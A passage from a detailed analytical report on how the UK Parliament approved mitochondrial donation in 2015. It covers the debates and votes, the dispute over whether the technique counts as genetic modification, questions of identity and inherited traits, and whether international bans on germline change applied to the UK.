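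Ministers decided to proceed anyway. Their written statement of July 2014, published in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, gave several reasons, including that the consultation had never been about whether to allow the technique in principle. That is a fair reason not to treat the 1,152 opposing responses as a referendum result. The respondents were also self-selected, and the HFEA had already surveyed a representative sample.

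Ministers also noted that people who commented on the detail of the regulations were generally positive about it. This is weak evidence of support, because people who oppose a regulation have little reason to suggest better wording for it. The comments did, however, lead the government to add provisions on consent to the storage and use of eggs and embryos.

The statement also relied on the expert panel's third review and acknowledged that the panel wanted more experiments before treatment began. Ministers promised to consider this further before putting a draft to Parliament.

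A poll cast some doubt on the claim of general support. Bruce told MPs that a ComRes poll the weekend before the vote had found 41% of people against the proposals and 21% in favour. The other 38% presumably had no firm view. The two findings may be compatible, because answers about an unfamiliar technique depend heavily on how the question describes it, and the HFEA had given some of its participants much more information. But the evidence was weaker than Luciana Berger, speaking for the Labour opposition, suggested when she told the Commons that consultations had found "broad public support".

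### A text that Parliament could not amend

The government laid the final draft before Parliament on 17 December 2014 under the affirmative procedure, which requires both Houses to approve it. Members could only accept or reject the whole text, whereas they can propose changes to any clause of a bill.

Members could still try to amend the motion to approve the draft regulations. In the Lords, Lord Deben, a Conservative peer and former minister, proposed an amendment that would have replaced approval with a refusal. It also called on the government to lay no new draft until a joint committee of both Houses had reported on safety, on compliance with European and domestic law, and on the key definitions. Law & Religion UK's *Mitochondrial donation approved in UK law* (2015) calls this a "fatal amendment" because it would have blocked the draft. In the Commons, Bruce tabled an alternative motion,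 but under the procedure MPs could not vote on it.

The single vote on both techniques mattered most to members who accepted only one of them. Lord Deben had no ethical objection to MST, which moves a spindle between unfertilised eggs. Lord Alton objected that PNT destroys embryos, and complained that the draft combined the two techniques. Lord Patel, a doctor who led the scientific case for approval in the Lords, replied that nobody knew which was safer. PNT might carry over more of the mother's mitochondria, while MST had a higher risk of damaging the chromosomes, and he thought clinicians and the HFEA should choose as the evidence developed. This is a good reason to permit both techniques, but it does not explain why the government put them in one draft, since two drafts could have permitted both and let members vote on each.

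### The votes

The Commons approved the Regulations on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, in a free vote, where parties do not instruct their MPs how to vote. Jane Ellison, the public health minister, called it "a bold step" but "a considered and informed one". Supporters emphasised that almost 2,500 women of child-bearing age in Britain were at risk of passing on mitochondrial disease.

Some opponents rejected the treatment on principle. Bruce objected to creating and destroying two embryos to make a third. Frank Dobson, a former Labour Health Secretary, respected that view but thought people who held it did not need to argue about safety as well. Bruce had already said that her opposition in principle was no reason to deny her safety concerns a fair hearing.

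Steve Baker, a Conservative, argued that only use in humans could settle whether the techniques were safe, so the first children would bear a risk that nobody could measure in advance. When the Labour MP Graham Stringer asked him to weigh that risk against the certainty that the children of affected mothers would suffer, Baker replied that he might have taken a different view of a cure for living patients, which mitochondrial donation does not offer.

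The reply is partly persuasive. Stringer overstated the certainty that a child would be sick, since many carriers have healthy children, and women could also avoid the risk by using a donor's egg. But women who wanted a genetically related child and could not use embryo testing had no safer option than mitochondrial donation.

The Lords debated the draft for at least three and a half hours on 24 February and rejected Lord Deben's amendment by 280 votes to 48. They then approved the Regulations without a further vote. UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015) lists how each member voted. Most voting members of every large group opposed the amendment: Labour by 98 to 8, the Conservatives by 74 to 16, the Liberal Democrats by 53 to 4 and the independent crossbenchers by 50 to 11. Four of the five bishops who voted backed it.

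Some of the 48 supported mitochondrial donation. Lord Deben opened by saying he was in favour of it. The Bishop of Carlisle, who spoke for the Church of England on medical ethics, was also "basically very much in favour", according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, but wanted the outstanding tests finished first.

Baroness O'Loan supported the amendment for another reason, the health of egg donors. The drugs that make a woman produce many eggs at once can overstimulate her ovaries. Citing the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, she said this affects up to one woman in three to some degree, and that 3 to 8% of IVF cycles involve a moderate or severe case. Lord Alton added that Newcastle was already offering donors £500 a cycle. Lord Winston, a fertility specialist, replied that in his experience donors came forward readily to help families with serious diseases, but this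 did not address the risk to the donors' health.

### Was it rushed?

Opponents in both Houses accused the government of haste. Baroness Scotland, a former Attorney General, asked whether the government would have been in such a hurry without a general election approaching. She thought a joint committee could settle the open questions fairly quickly.

Supporters replied by pointing to the years of review and debate. Craven and colleagues count 17 years of debate, starting with a 1998 report that recommended research on human embryos to develop treatments for mitochondrial disease. Ellison listed the reviews and consultations, three parliamentary debates and more than 200 parliamentary questions. Earl Howe, the health minister in the Lords, argued that it would be "cruel and perverse" to make families wait longer than necessary, as quoted in Progress Educational Trust's *House of Lords gives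 green light to mitochondrial donation*. Lord Ribeiro, a surgeon, described meeting a mother who had lost a baby at 18 months and feared that she would soon be too old for the treatment.

The subject had been studied for a long time, but much of that work concerned research or the general principle. The Commons voted only 48 days, including Christmas, after the final draft of the regulations was published. The Commons Science and Technology Committee had held one evidence session, in October 2014, after which its chair wrote that Parliament had enough information to decide. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, which checks the legal drafting of regulations, considered the final text and did not endorse a barrister's claim that the regulations broke European law. No committee carried out the broader inquiry that Lord Deben wanted.

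Such an inquiry might have delayed families only slightly, because the Regulations were not due to take effect until October 2015. The greater danger was that a new government might not have found time for another draft after the election.

### Was the debate too short?

The Commons debate lasted 90 minutes. The Speaker limited backbenchers to six minutes each and later to four. Peter Bone, a Conservative, suggested withdrawing the motion and bringing it back the following week with more time. Lord Alton contrasted the 90 minutes with the 90 hours Parliament had spent on fox hunting. MPs had discussed the subject in March and September 2014, but neither debate was part of the formal process (Law & Religion UK, *MPs debate "Three-person IVF" (again)*, 2014).

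Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, for Labour, agreed that 90 minutes was too short. But after reading the debate, he thought MPs had heard both sides and were able to decide. The transcript partly supports his view. Cheryl Gillan, a Conservative, asked whether diseases caused by faults in nuclear DNA would remain after the change. Berger did not know, and MPs did not learn that they would until the minister's closing speech.

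Lord Patel made a more serious error in the longer Lords debate. Opponents had raised a case from China, published in 2003, in which a team used pronuclear transfer (PNT) to treat infertility. Doctors transferred five embryos and the woman conceived triplets. They removed one fetus, and the other two later died. Lord Patel told the House that the technique was an injection of cytoplasm and had nothing to do with mitochondrial donation. Lord Alton then produced the paper, which described nuclear transfer, and Lord Patel conceded that the case had involved PNT.

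Even after the correction, the case was not strong evidence against PNT. The clinician involved had blamed the multiple pregnancy and its complications, and British rules would not have allowed the transfer of five embryos. But a peer who relied on Lord Patel's first account would have dismissed the case for the wrong reason.

More time could have changed how members voted, but it would not have let either House improve the text. The majorities were 254 in the Commons and 232 in the Lords, so a great many members would have had to vote differently to reverse either result.

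### Unfinished experiments and the question of who judged safety

The complaint best supported by the documents was that the experiments were incomplete. Bruce told MPs that the tests recommended by the HFEA's panel had not been completed, written up and submitted for independent review. The Bishop of Carlisle thought they should have been complete before the vote. Baroness Hollins, a psychiatrist, quoted the panel's statement that further work was needed before clinical use.

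Ellison replied that people had misunderstood the word "critical". According to an HFEA briefing note that the panel endorsed, the experiments could take place before or after Parliament approved the Regulations. Lord Patel added that the panel had already seen the missing data. He said the researchers had not made the data public because journals would not accept them afterwards.

The minister's reading fits the panel's reports, in which the panel asked for the experiments to be done before treatment and did not mention a vote, but it fits less well with the 2008 promise. In 2011 the panel had advised that the critical experiments should be done before the techniques were considered safe and effective, and in 2014 two of them still needed work. If the government meant to wait until the techniques were judged safe and effective before using its power, it moved too early.

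Supporters replied that the vote would not start any treatment. David Willetts, a former science minister, told MPs that they were only allowing the HFEA to decide whether to license it, once the regulator had assessed the risks. Sir Edward Leigh, a Conservative opponent, disagreed, saying "this is the final decision". Parliament would have no further vote on either technique, but the HFEA could still refuse a licence.

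Members had heard different accounts of whether it was their job to judge safety. Baroness Hollins recalled that Evan Harris, an MP who championed the 2008 Act, had said at the time that Parliament would not pass the regulations if it decided the techniques were not safe enough. According to the Conservative MP David Burrowes, the explanatory note to the 2015 draft also invited Parliament to consider whether they were safe enough for treatment. In the debates, many supporters left that decision to the HFEA. The Regulations contained no safety test that would bind the HFEA, so families had to rely on the regulator to insist on seeing the evidence. Its panel reviewed the evidence for a fourth time in 2016.

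## The argument that mitochondrial donation is not genetic modification

Ministers denied that they were asking Parliament to allow the genetic modification of human beings. When MPs pressed Jane Ellison on this in the Commons debate, she replied that the term had no internationally accepted definition and that mitochondrial donation was not genetic modification. The government did accept that the treatment modifies the germline, because a girl born from it can pass the donor's mtDNA to her children. Whether a treatment can modify the germline without being genetic modification depends on how genetic modification is defined.

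### The working definition

The Department of Health published a "working definition" of genetic modification in July 2014, in its response to the consultation on the draft regulations. George Freeman, a minister, repeated it that September in a written answer to Parliament, *In Vitro Fertilisation* (2014). It defines genetic modification as "the germ-line modification of nuclear DNA (in the chromosomes)" that can pass to future generations. Under this definition, mitochondrial donation does not count because it leaves the DNA of the chromosomes unchanged. Gene therapy on a patient's blood cells does not count either, because the patient's children do not inherit the change.

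The definition had no legal effect. The Act bans clinics from altering nuclear or mitochondrial DNA, whether or not the alteration is called genetic modification, and that term does not appear in the Regulations. The definition mattered in the public argument, where opponents warned of "GM babies".

Sally Davies, the Chief Medical Officer for England, took responsibility for the definition of genetic modification when she gave evidence to MPs in October 2014. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014) records her saying that people had been using "genetic modification", "GM" and "germline" in mixed and odd ways, and that a discussion needed fixed meanings. She said the definition was there "so that we can have a conversation and know what we are talking about", and did not present it as a scientific finding. She invited anyone with a clearer definition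 to send it in.

It is less clear who else helped to settle the definition. BioNews, a newsletter on genetics and fertility, reported an official defence that the government had agreed it "with expert scientists". But in response to a parliamentary question about whether the department had consulted three named scientists, including two members of the HFEA's expert panel, Freeman (2014), in *Hereditary Diseases*, mentioned only the Chief Medical Officer as having helped.

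Some scientists thought this argument dishonest. In The Independent's *Scientists accuse government of dishonesty over GM babies*, Lord Winston supported the decision to allow the treatment but called the justification "bizarre". "Of course mitochondrial transfer is genetic modification", he said, rejecting the comparison with a transplant or a blood transfusion. David King, of the pressure group Human Genetics Alert, thought the government simply did not want people like him saying that it was legalising GM babies. Nancy Lee of the Wellcome Trust, which funded the research, replied in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to exclusive in the Independent* that nobody had ever suggested the technique left DNA unaltered. She thought the choice of words mattered much less than the scrutiny the treatment had received.

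The charge of dishonesty seems too strong, because the department published its definition and admitted that the change was heritable. But Freeman's answer also said, without qualification, that the techniques "do not constitute genetic modification". A reader could easily mistake this for a finding about the techniques, when it followed from how the department had chosen to define the term.

A definition also doesn't resolve objections to heritable changes. Someone who opposes them because a mistake could harm several generations has the same reason to worry whether the DNA is nuclear or mitochondrial. To reassure that person, the government needed to explain why changing nuclear DNA is worse. Davies argued that nuclear DNA "makes us who we are and how we are", whereas mitochondrial genes supply energy. The HFEA had relied on much the same idea nine years earlier, when deciding whether to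 allow the Newcastle team's research.

### The 2005 appeal

The Newcastle researchers wanted to try PNT on abnormally fertilised eggs from couples having IVF. An HFEA committee refused them a licence because the Act did not then allow research that involved "altering the genetic structure of any cell while it forms part of an embryo". Doug Turnbull, the neurologist who led the team, appealed. The researchers obtained their licence after 18 months and three hearings. Pincock's *UK grants mitochondrial license* dates the decision to 8 September 2005.

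The appeal committee had to consider two prohibitions, one of which forbade replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell with one from elsewhere. The committee accepted that a newly fertilised egg has two pronuclei and never a single nucleus, so this rule did not apply.

The ban on altering "genetic structure" was more difficult. According to BioNews, the committee heard that the phrase had no precise scientific meaning. Scott and Wilkinson (2017), in *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity*, a study of the British and American debates, set out how the committee arrived at a narrow reading:

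- It accepted that scientists, if pressed, would take the phrase to concern nuclear genes that produce heritable characteristics.
- It thought a lay person would understand it as a change to the genes or genome *and* to the heritable characteristics that result.
- It concluded that Parliament in 1990 had wanted to stop people from creating human beings with characteristics chosen in advance.

The committee then reasoned that PNT would change the embryo's genetic "constitution or composition" but not its structure, because the nuclear material "overrides" the DNA in the mitochondria. It also accepted that mtDNA is "not associated with identity", a phrase that Jones and Holme (2013) quoted and criticised in *Relatively (im) material*.

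Part of this reasoning is hard to accept. If nuclear DNA overrode mtDNA, a mutation in mtDNA would do no harm and nobody would need the treatment. A disease that passes from mother to child is also a heritable characteristic, and the research was meant to lead to a way of removing it.

The argument from Parliament's purpose is much better. CORDIS's *HFEA awards licence for pioneering mitochondrial research* reports that the researchers would never allow the eggs to develop into babies, so the experiments were far from creating people with chosen characteristics. That was a good reason to license the research, but it gave less support to a treatment intended to produce a child with different mtDNA.

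In a comparison that stuck, the Newcastle geneticist John Burn said that replacing faulty mitochondria was like changing the battery in a camera, which does not affect what is on the film. The comparison works for the energy that mitochondria supply, but unlike batteries, they carry some of the genes needed to make more mitochondria, and mothers pass these genes to their children.

Jones and Holme traced the committee's mistake to two meanings of "gene" that the philosopher Lenny Moss has distinguished. The word can mean a gene "for" a visible trait, such as blue eyes, or a stretch of DNA that the cell uses. Mitochondrial genes do not look like genes in the first sense, but neither do many nuclear genes. Later British advisers were more careful. In 2010 the Human Genetics Commission, which then advised the government, warned against "crude geneticism", the habit of measuring identity by percentages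 of DNA. By 2012 the HFEA had acknowledged the criticism of its 2005 position and thought the question of personal identity would probably remain unanswerable.

Scott and Wilkinson think the 2005 decision shaped the later debate. Without the narrow reading, Parliament would have had to amend the Act before the research could go ahead. The 2014 definition made the same distinction between nuclear and mitochondrial DNA, six years after Parliament had replaced "genetic structure" with wording that names both.

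### Which DNA, and what the embryologist does to it

Scott and Wilkinson found two distinctions behind the government's position. The main one is between changing nuclear DNA and changing mitochondrial DNA. The other is between replacing a whole set of DNA and altering the sequence within it.

Davies relied on the contrast between nuclear and mitochondrial DNA. She told the MPs that nuclear DNA determines people's personalities, heights and weights, and whether they go bald, while the 37 mitochondrial genes are "about energy for the cell". Supporters often added that mitochondrial DNA is very small. Robin Lovell-Badge, a geneticist on the HFEA's expert panel, had earlier called it "a tiny, tiny bit of DNA" and said it carried no characteristics except working mitochondria.

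The argument from size is weak, because the effect of a genetic change does not depend on how much DNA it involves. Sickle cell disease, Davies's own medical specialty, results from a change to one letter of nuclear DNA. The claim about what mitochondrial genes do is more serious, and depends on evidence about traits.

Lovell-Badge told the committee of MPs that experimental biologists generally use "genetic modification" to mean changing particular DNA sequences. He did not regard mitochondrial donation as genetic modification because it replaces one intact mitochondrial genome with another. He added that such swaps happen "through natural reproduction". A man chooses his children's mtDNA when he chooses their mother, and the treatment would give a woman a similar choice.

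Edward Morrow, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Sussex, asked Lovell-Badge how something could be germline modification and not be genetic. Lovell-Badge answered that the panel had always admitted mitochondrial donation was germline modification, which did not really address the question. Peter Braude, another panel member, tried to help by saying that the parents' genome was not modified but moved "into another bag".

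Braude also argued that fertility clinics had been affecting later generations for years. When a man is infertile because of a genetic fault, a doctor can inject one of his few sperm into an egg, and a son may inherit the fault. Braude was right that clinics accept heritable consequences. But that son inherits DNA his father already had, whereas a girl born from mitochondrial donation inherits mtDNA from a woman outside the family. The comparison is useful for showing that heritability alone does not make a treatment unacceptable, but it does not show that mitochondrial donation is not genetic modification.

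Lovell-Badge's argument about choosing a partner has a similar limit. A man who chooses his children's mother chooses half their nuclear DNA as well as their mtDNA. If that choice made swapping mtDNA an ordinary part of reproduction, it would make swapping chromosomes ordinary too.

Although supporters used the two distinctions together, they do not always give the same answer. Applied to four possible changes to an embryo, they come apart in the middle two cases:

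| Change | Genetic modification under the department's definition? | Genetic modification in Lovell-Badge's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the mtDNA with a donor's | No | No |
| Editing a mutation in the mtDNA | No | Yes |
| Replacing a whole chromosome with a donor's | Yes | No |
| Editing a gene in the nucleus | Yes | Yes |

Under the department's definition, a minister could have said that editing the sequence of an embryo's mtDNA was not genetic modification. Few people who were convinced by the argument from replacement would have agreed. Mitochondrial donation did not count as genetic modification by either standard, so nobody in 2014 had to say which one mattered.

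The contrast between replacing and altering also fits badly with the law. The HFEA's *Third scientific review* explained that the Act did not yet permit the techniques because each "replaces (and thereby alters)" the mtDNA of the egg or embryo. To reconcile the two, Scott and Wilkinson suggest that the embryologist alters the genetic composition of the egg or embryo without altering any molecule of mtDNA. This is accurate, but anyone who objects to changing what descendants inherit can accept it and still object.

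### The American committee that called it genetic modification

In February 2016 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine reported on the same techniques at the request of the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The committee used the FDA's definition of genetic modification, "changes to the genetic material within a cell". As Scott and Wilkinson describe, it concluded that mitochondrial donation *is* genetic modification. The techniques do not edit the mtDNA, but they combine one woman's nuclear DNA with another's mtDNA, which neither natural conception nor any other fertility treatment would do. The committee called the change a germline modification only when the child is a girl.

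The National Academies' *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques* (2016) lists further reasons for care. Doctors could not at present reverse the change, it would affect every type of cell in the child's body, and any harm might persist for generations. The committee still thought trials could be ethical. Jeffrey Kahn, its chair, said in the National Academies' *Clinical investigations of mitochondrial replacement techniques are ethically permissible* that conditions on their use could avoid the main problems, so there was no need to ban the techniques altogether.

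According to BioCentury's *IOM addresses mitochondrial replacement therapy*, the committee advised the FDA to consider limiting trials to women at risk of passing on a life-threatening disease. Trials would use only male embryos at first, but might later include female ones. Impact Ethics' *A Cautious Approach to Mitochondrial Replacement* (2016) calls this restriction notably more cautious than the British approach, which has no such limit. The advice had little immediate effect because Congress had recently barred the FDA from deciding whether the techniques were safe and effective.

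Like the British, the American committee contrasted the replacement of "whole, intact" mitochondrial genomes with the editing of nuclear DNA, and thought that most people associate nuclear DNA with the physical and behavioural traits that make relatives alike. But it used these points to explain why mitochondrial donation might be an acceptable kind of genetic modification. The British government could have made the same case. Its reasons would have been no weaker, although defending a heritable genetic modification in the Commons would have been politically harder.

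### Would the treatment change who the child is?

Davies's phrase "who we are" implies that mitochondrial donation does not change a child's identity, but that altering nuclear DNA would. Scott and Wilkinson tested this claim by separating three meanings of identity.

*Numerical identity* means being one and the same individual. A woman of 80 is numerically identical to the girl in her old school photograph, however little they resemble each other. The question of numerical identity here is whether the child born after the treatment is the same child who would otherwise have been born with the disease.

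Maternal spindle transfer (MST) probably changes which child is born. Suppose an embryologist has collected one egg from a patient. She could fertilise it straight away, or first move its spindle into a donor's egg. With the transfer, fertilisation happens later and in a different egg, and almost certainly involves a different sperm. Each of a man's sperm carries a different selection of his DNA, so the two possible children would differ in their nuclear DNA roughly as siblings do. Many philosophers hold that a person could not have come from a different egg or sperm. If they are right, MST leads to the birth of a different child, who is much less likely to have the disease, rather than sparing a particular child from it.

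PNT takes place after the sperm has entered the egg. The embryo already has the nuclear DNA it will keep, and the embryologist gives it new mitochondria. There is therefore a stronger case than with MST that the same individual exists before and after the procedure and benefits from it. A girl born after PNT could think, "Without this I would have been ill," but a girl born after MST could not truthfully think so, because without MST she would probably not exist.

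Even for PNT, whether the treatment changes who is born depends on what it is compared with. Without it, the couple might have conceived naturally in a different month, with a different egg and sperm. Scott and Wilkinson therefore accept that every use of mitochondrial donation may change who is born, if one considers the couple's whole decision and not only the laboratory procedure.

None of this makes MST wrong. Scott and Wilkinson give the example of a woman who learns that her intended sperm donor carries a serious genetic disease and chooses another man. Hardly anyone would blame her for changing which child she will have. People also change which child they will have when they put off having children until they finish a degree. But the argument does affect how the treatment should be described. British officials often called mitochondrial donation a therapy for the future child, while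 the American committee denied that it was. If MST selects which child is born, the American description is more accurate for MST, and objections to selecting people apply to it more directly than to PNT. This is awkward for those, like Lord Deben, who accepted MST but not PNT, because the technique they preferred is harder to describe as treating anyone.

Some changes to nuclear DNA would not change numerical identity. Scott and Wilkinson imagine scientists editing an embryo to make the resulting person's fingers a millimetre longer. It would be odd to say that this edit destroyed one individual and created another. In this sense, the government draws its line in the wrong place, because MST can change who is born and a small nuclear edit need not.

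*Qualitative identity* concerns what a person is like. In this sense, the claim that mitochondrial donation changes nothing is plainly false, because a child without severe mitochondrial disease will have very different experiences from a child with it, and perhaps a different character. The treatment is intended to make this difference. Scott and Wilkinson point out that most medicine also changes qualitative identity, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics had already argued that what matters is whether the change is bad for the person.

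*Narrative identity* is a person's own sense of who she is, including her values, her history and the people she feels connected to. One might object to an intervention in an adult because it changed these without her consent or made her untrue to herself. An early embryo has no values to betray and cannot consent, so Scott and Wilkinson conclude that only harm is relevant. A child born through mitochondrial donation might be troubled by being one of the first such children, by newspaper stories about "three-parent babies", or by questions about the donor. A child with an edited nuclear gene might be troubled by feeling designed, or might think of the edit as other people think of a childhood vaccination. Scott and Wilkinson found no good reason to expect the problem to be worse in one group than in the other.

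Mitochondrial DNA also identifies people in a more literal way. Jones and Holme note that forensic scientists use it to identify skeletons and genealogists use it to trace maternal ancestry. If a child born from mitochondrial donation took such a test, the result would point mainly to the donor's maternal line, not the mother's. That may never matter to the child, but it is odd for DNA that the HFEA had described as having nothing to do with identity.

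### Evidence that mtDNA affects traits

The government also claimed, more narrowly, that the techniques "do not alter personal characteristics and traits". Freeman told Parliament that this reflected the HFEA expert panel's report of April 2011.

The government's claim that replacing mtDNA makes no difference to traits cannot be literally true, because the treatment is meant to prevent blindness, muscle weakness and other effects of faulty mtDNA. The government presumably meant that exchanging one *healthy* version for another makes no difference. Morrow disputed that claim in his evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee.

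A mother passes on all her mtDNA along with half her nuclear DNA, so, in Morrow's account, natural selection tends to favour combinations of the two that work well together. Half the nuclear DNA of a naturally conceived child has already worked with the same mtDNA in the mother, but after mitochondrial donation none of the child's nuclear DNA has worked with the donor's mtDNA before. Morrow called the possible result mismatching and thought clinics should warn parents about it, though he did not say that it ruled out the treatment.

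He cited a statistical analysis of about 500 estimates from 61 studies in 29 species, which found that changing the combination of nuclear DNA and cytoplasm had an effect overall. He also mentioned seven studies linking mismatches to heart muscle disease, type 2 diabetes, hearing loss and mitochondrial function.

Lovell-Badge did not dispute the animal results but thought they had little bearing on people. Many came from inbred animals with the same nuclear DNA, which makes a small effect of mtDNA easier to detect. In humans, thousands of nuclear genes differ from person to person and would hide such an effect. Morrow replied that some studies had found the effect without using inbred animals.

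Turnbull argued that people mix mitochondrial and nuclear genomes all the time. The arithmetic supports this, since a woman gets all her mtDNA, but on average only 1/64 (about 1.6%) of her nuclear DNA, from her direct maternal ancestor six generations back. Turnbull added that his national diagnostic service did not see more mitochondrial disease in people with a European mitochondrial type and mainly African nuclear DNA. If large mismatches caused serious disease, one would expect to see more of it in this group. But a clinic that sees patients with diagnosed diseases would not notice small differences in stamina or hearing.

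Klopstock and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers exchanged mitochondria between animals. When the exchange was between very distantly related mouse lines, the mitochondrial and nuclear genomes were incompatible enough to interfere with reproduction. Exchanges within a species, in mice and in monkeys, produced fertile offspring that grew normally and were indistinguishable from controls. Human mtDNA varies comparatively little, even between distant populations, so Klopstock and colleagues thought incompatibility unlikely in people.

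All this makes a serious mismatch in a human child improbable, but it does not establish that healthy versions of mtDNA have no influence on traits. The analysis of 61 studies is evidence that they can influence traits in animals, though an average across species does not predict how large the effect would be in humans, or even whether it would be harmful. Lovell-Badge himself told the MPs that if such problems did occur, "you would probably never ever know". This is reassuring for parents, but it is a weaker claim than the government's. Davies's list of nuclear traits also began with personality, and the conditions that Morrow named are all physical, so they do not show whether healthy variation in mtDNA affects the mind.

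The expert panel suggested matching the donor's broad mtDNA type to the mother's, which was a sensible response to this uncertainty. Morrow warned that matching might not remove the risk, because even a one-letter difference can have an effect. Braude worried that a clinic without a matched donor might refuse a family because of a theoretical risk.

### What is left of the argument

The claim about identity fails, and the definition adds no support for it. But supporters of mitochondrial donation had other reasons for treating it more leniently than nuclear editing, and some of these are sound.

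One difference is that mitochondrial donation does not allow fine control. An embryologist who edits nuclear DNA could in principle target a particular gene and so, where a trait depends on few genes, a particular trait. In mitochondrial donation, she uses the donor's whole mitochondrial genome unchanged. Scott and Wilkinson consider this a real difference because worries about "designer babies" are mostly about precise control, and because such control would make it easier to move from preventing disease to enhancing healthy children.

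The difference is one of degree. Lovell-Badge mentioned a study of Ashkenazi Jews that found a very weak link between certain types of mtDNA and a lower risk of diabetes, and said that a different type from the mother's might sometimes be better for the child. A clinic that chose donors for this reason would be attempting a modest enhancement, but it would have few options and could not combine the best parts of several donors' mtDNA.

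A second reason is risk, because the donor's mtDNA has already supported a healthy woman and, usually, her maternal relatives, whereas an edited sequence might be one that no human has ever had. Scott and Wilkinson reject the version of this argument that some people base on a preference for the natural over the artificial, and accept naturalness only as a rough guide to danger. Mitochondrial mutations are themselves natural, but choosing among existing genomes tends to change a population slowly, while new sequences could have larger effects. The guide can still mislead. An edit might restore a faulty nuclear gene to the version that most people carry, which would add no new sequence to the population and would have as long a record of safety as a donor's mtDNA.

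Even that careful edit would differ from mitochondrial donation in what it could lead to. A clinic that can reliably correct one nuclear gene can use much the same method on others, including genes unrelated to disease. Skill at moving pronuclei gives an embryologist no comparable power over height or eye colour. A legislature worried about where nuclear editing might lead can therefore reasonably permit mitochondrial donation first, while still calling both genetic modification.

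## International bans on germline change and whether they bound the UK

The government could choose its own definition of genetic modification, but opponents also said that mitochondrial donation broke international law, which uses other terms. Scott and Wilkinson record that Sir Edward Leigh asked the Commons whether the UK wanted to become "a rogue state in terms of bioethics".

British ministers and their supporters gave two replies to the charge that mitochondrial donation broke an international ban on germline change. They argued, sometimes in the same speech, that the ban did not bind the UK and that the UK had not breached it. Neither argument depends on the other. A country that never joined a treaty may lawfully do what the treaty forbids.

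Five texts are relevant:

| Text | What it provides | Force in the UK in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Parliamentary Assembly, recommendation on genetic engineering (1982) | A right to inherit "a genetic pattern which has not been artificially changed" | Not binding |
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 (1997) | Changes to the genome need a medical purpose, and are lawful only if the "aim is not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants" | None, because the UK had not joined |
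| UNESCO declaration on the human genome, Article 24 (1997) | UNESCO's bioethics committee should identify practices that "could be contrary to human dignity, such as germ-line interventions" | Not binding |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 3 | No "eugenic practices, in particular those aiming at the selection of persons" | Binding, but only when the UK was implementing EU law |
| EU Clinical Trials Directive, Article 9(6) (2001) | No gene therapy trials that modify the subject's "germ line genetic identity" | Binding, for trials of medicines |

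The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The UK is a member, but the Council's conventions bind only the members that ratify them.

### The Oviedo Convention and the dispute over "aim"

Vidalis (2022), in *Genome Editing in Human Gametes and Embryos*, describes Article 13 as the only binding international provision written specifically for genetic engineering in humans. By 2017, 29 states had ratified the convention. The UK had not signed it, so Article 13 could not make the Regulations unlawful. Lord Mackay of Clashfern, a former Lord Chancellor, made this point in the Lords, but he conceded that such a treaty "might have been difficult for us" had it been part of EU law (Hansard, *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015 Debate*, 2015).

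Mitochondrial donation plainly has a preventive purpose, as Article 13 requires. It is less clear whether it meets the article's condition about aim. Scott and Wilkinson point out that supporters in Britain described the aim as preventing the birth of a person with mitochondrial disease, but also noted that later generations would benefit. They ask whether that benefit is a second aim or only an effect that doctors foresee. Doctors know that chemotherapy can damage the DNA in a young man's sperm, for example, but nobody would say that they aim to damage it.

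A boy born after the treatment will not pass the change on, but if he is healthy, his parents and the clinic have what they wanted. This suggests that changing later generations was never the aim. Some supporters did hope that later generations would benefit too. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath told the Lords that they had within reach "the possibility of eradicating mitochondrial disease from families", according to Hansard.

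This defence works only if "descendants" begins with the child's own children. But the patient is the mother, and the child is her descendant. Vidalis takes "any descendants" to mean future persons, which would include the child. On that reading the defence fails, because the embryologist intends to change the child's mtDNA as a means of preventing the disease, just as a surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life intends the amputation.

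The narrower reading of "descendants" would also permit far more than mitochondrial donation. A clinic that corrected a nuclear gene for cystic fibrosis in an embryo could also say that it wanted only a healthy child. Article 13 would then forbid little except changes made to benefit grandchildren, which hardly anyone proposes. In *Human germline editing is not prohibited by the Oviedo Convention*, Beriain, Armaza and Sánchez (2019) argue that the text allows germline editing and is often misread. The Council of Europe reads Article 13 as prohibiting it.

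A lawyer could instead argue that "the human genome" in Article 13 means nuclear DNA. This reading would exempt mitochondrial donation but not the edit for cystic fibrosis. However, Article 13 does not contain that limit. The British working definition does, but it has no authority over a treaty. On its ordinary meaning, Article 13 probably covers mitochondrial donation, though Scott and Wilkinson treat "aim", "modification" and "genome" as open to interpretation.

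### The 1982 recommendation and the UNESCO declaration

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which consists of members of national parliaments, can recommend but not legislate. In a 1982 recommendation, it derived the right to an unchanged genetic pattern from Articles 2 and 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect life and forbid inhuman or degrading treatment. The UK is bound by that convention, so if the European Court of Human Rights had adopted the Assembly's reading, it would have been a much more serious obstacle than the Oviedo Convention. Scott and Wilkinson found in 2017 that the court had not done so in 35 years, and they doubt that the two articles could reasonably be read that way.

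The recommendation also makes an exception so that recognising the right does not hold back gene therapy, which the Assembly thought promising for the "treatment and eradication" of some inherited diseases. Scott and Wilkinson infer that the Assembly was leaving room for some germline treatment, since gene therapy on a patient's body cells cannot eradicate a disease that passes from parent to child. Mitochondrial donation would fit this exception well. Scott and Wilkinson also question whether a right to an unchanged genetic pattern should include a right to inherit a disease.

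*Heritable genome editing in human beings*, a report for the Assembly (Schennach, 2023), says that UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, settled for a declaration because its members would not have agreed on a binding treaty. Under Article 11 of the declaration, states "shall not" permit practices contrary to human dignity, such as reproductive cloning. But Article 24 says only that germline interventions *could be* contrary to dignity, and leaves UNESCO's bioethics committee to consider them.

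The government argued, rather than replying that the declaration was not binding, that mitochondrial donation, "aimed at preventing serious hereditary conditions", was not contrary to human dignity in the sense of Article 24. UNESCO's committee did not endorse that view. Later in 2015 it called for a moratorium on editing the human germline and described the ethical acceptability of mitochondrial donation as still open to debate, but it did not find a breach.

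### The two rules of EU law

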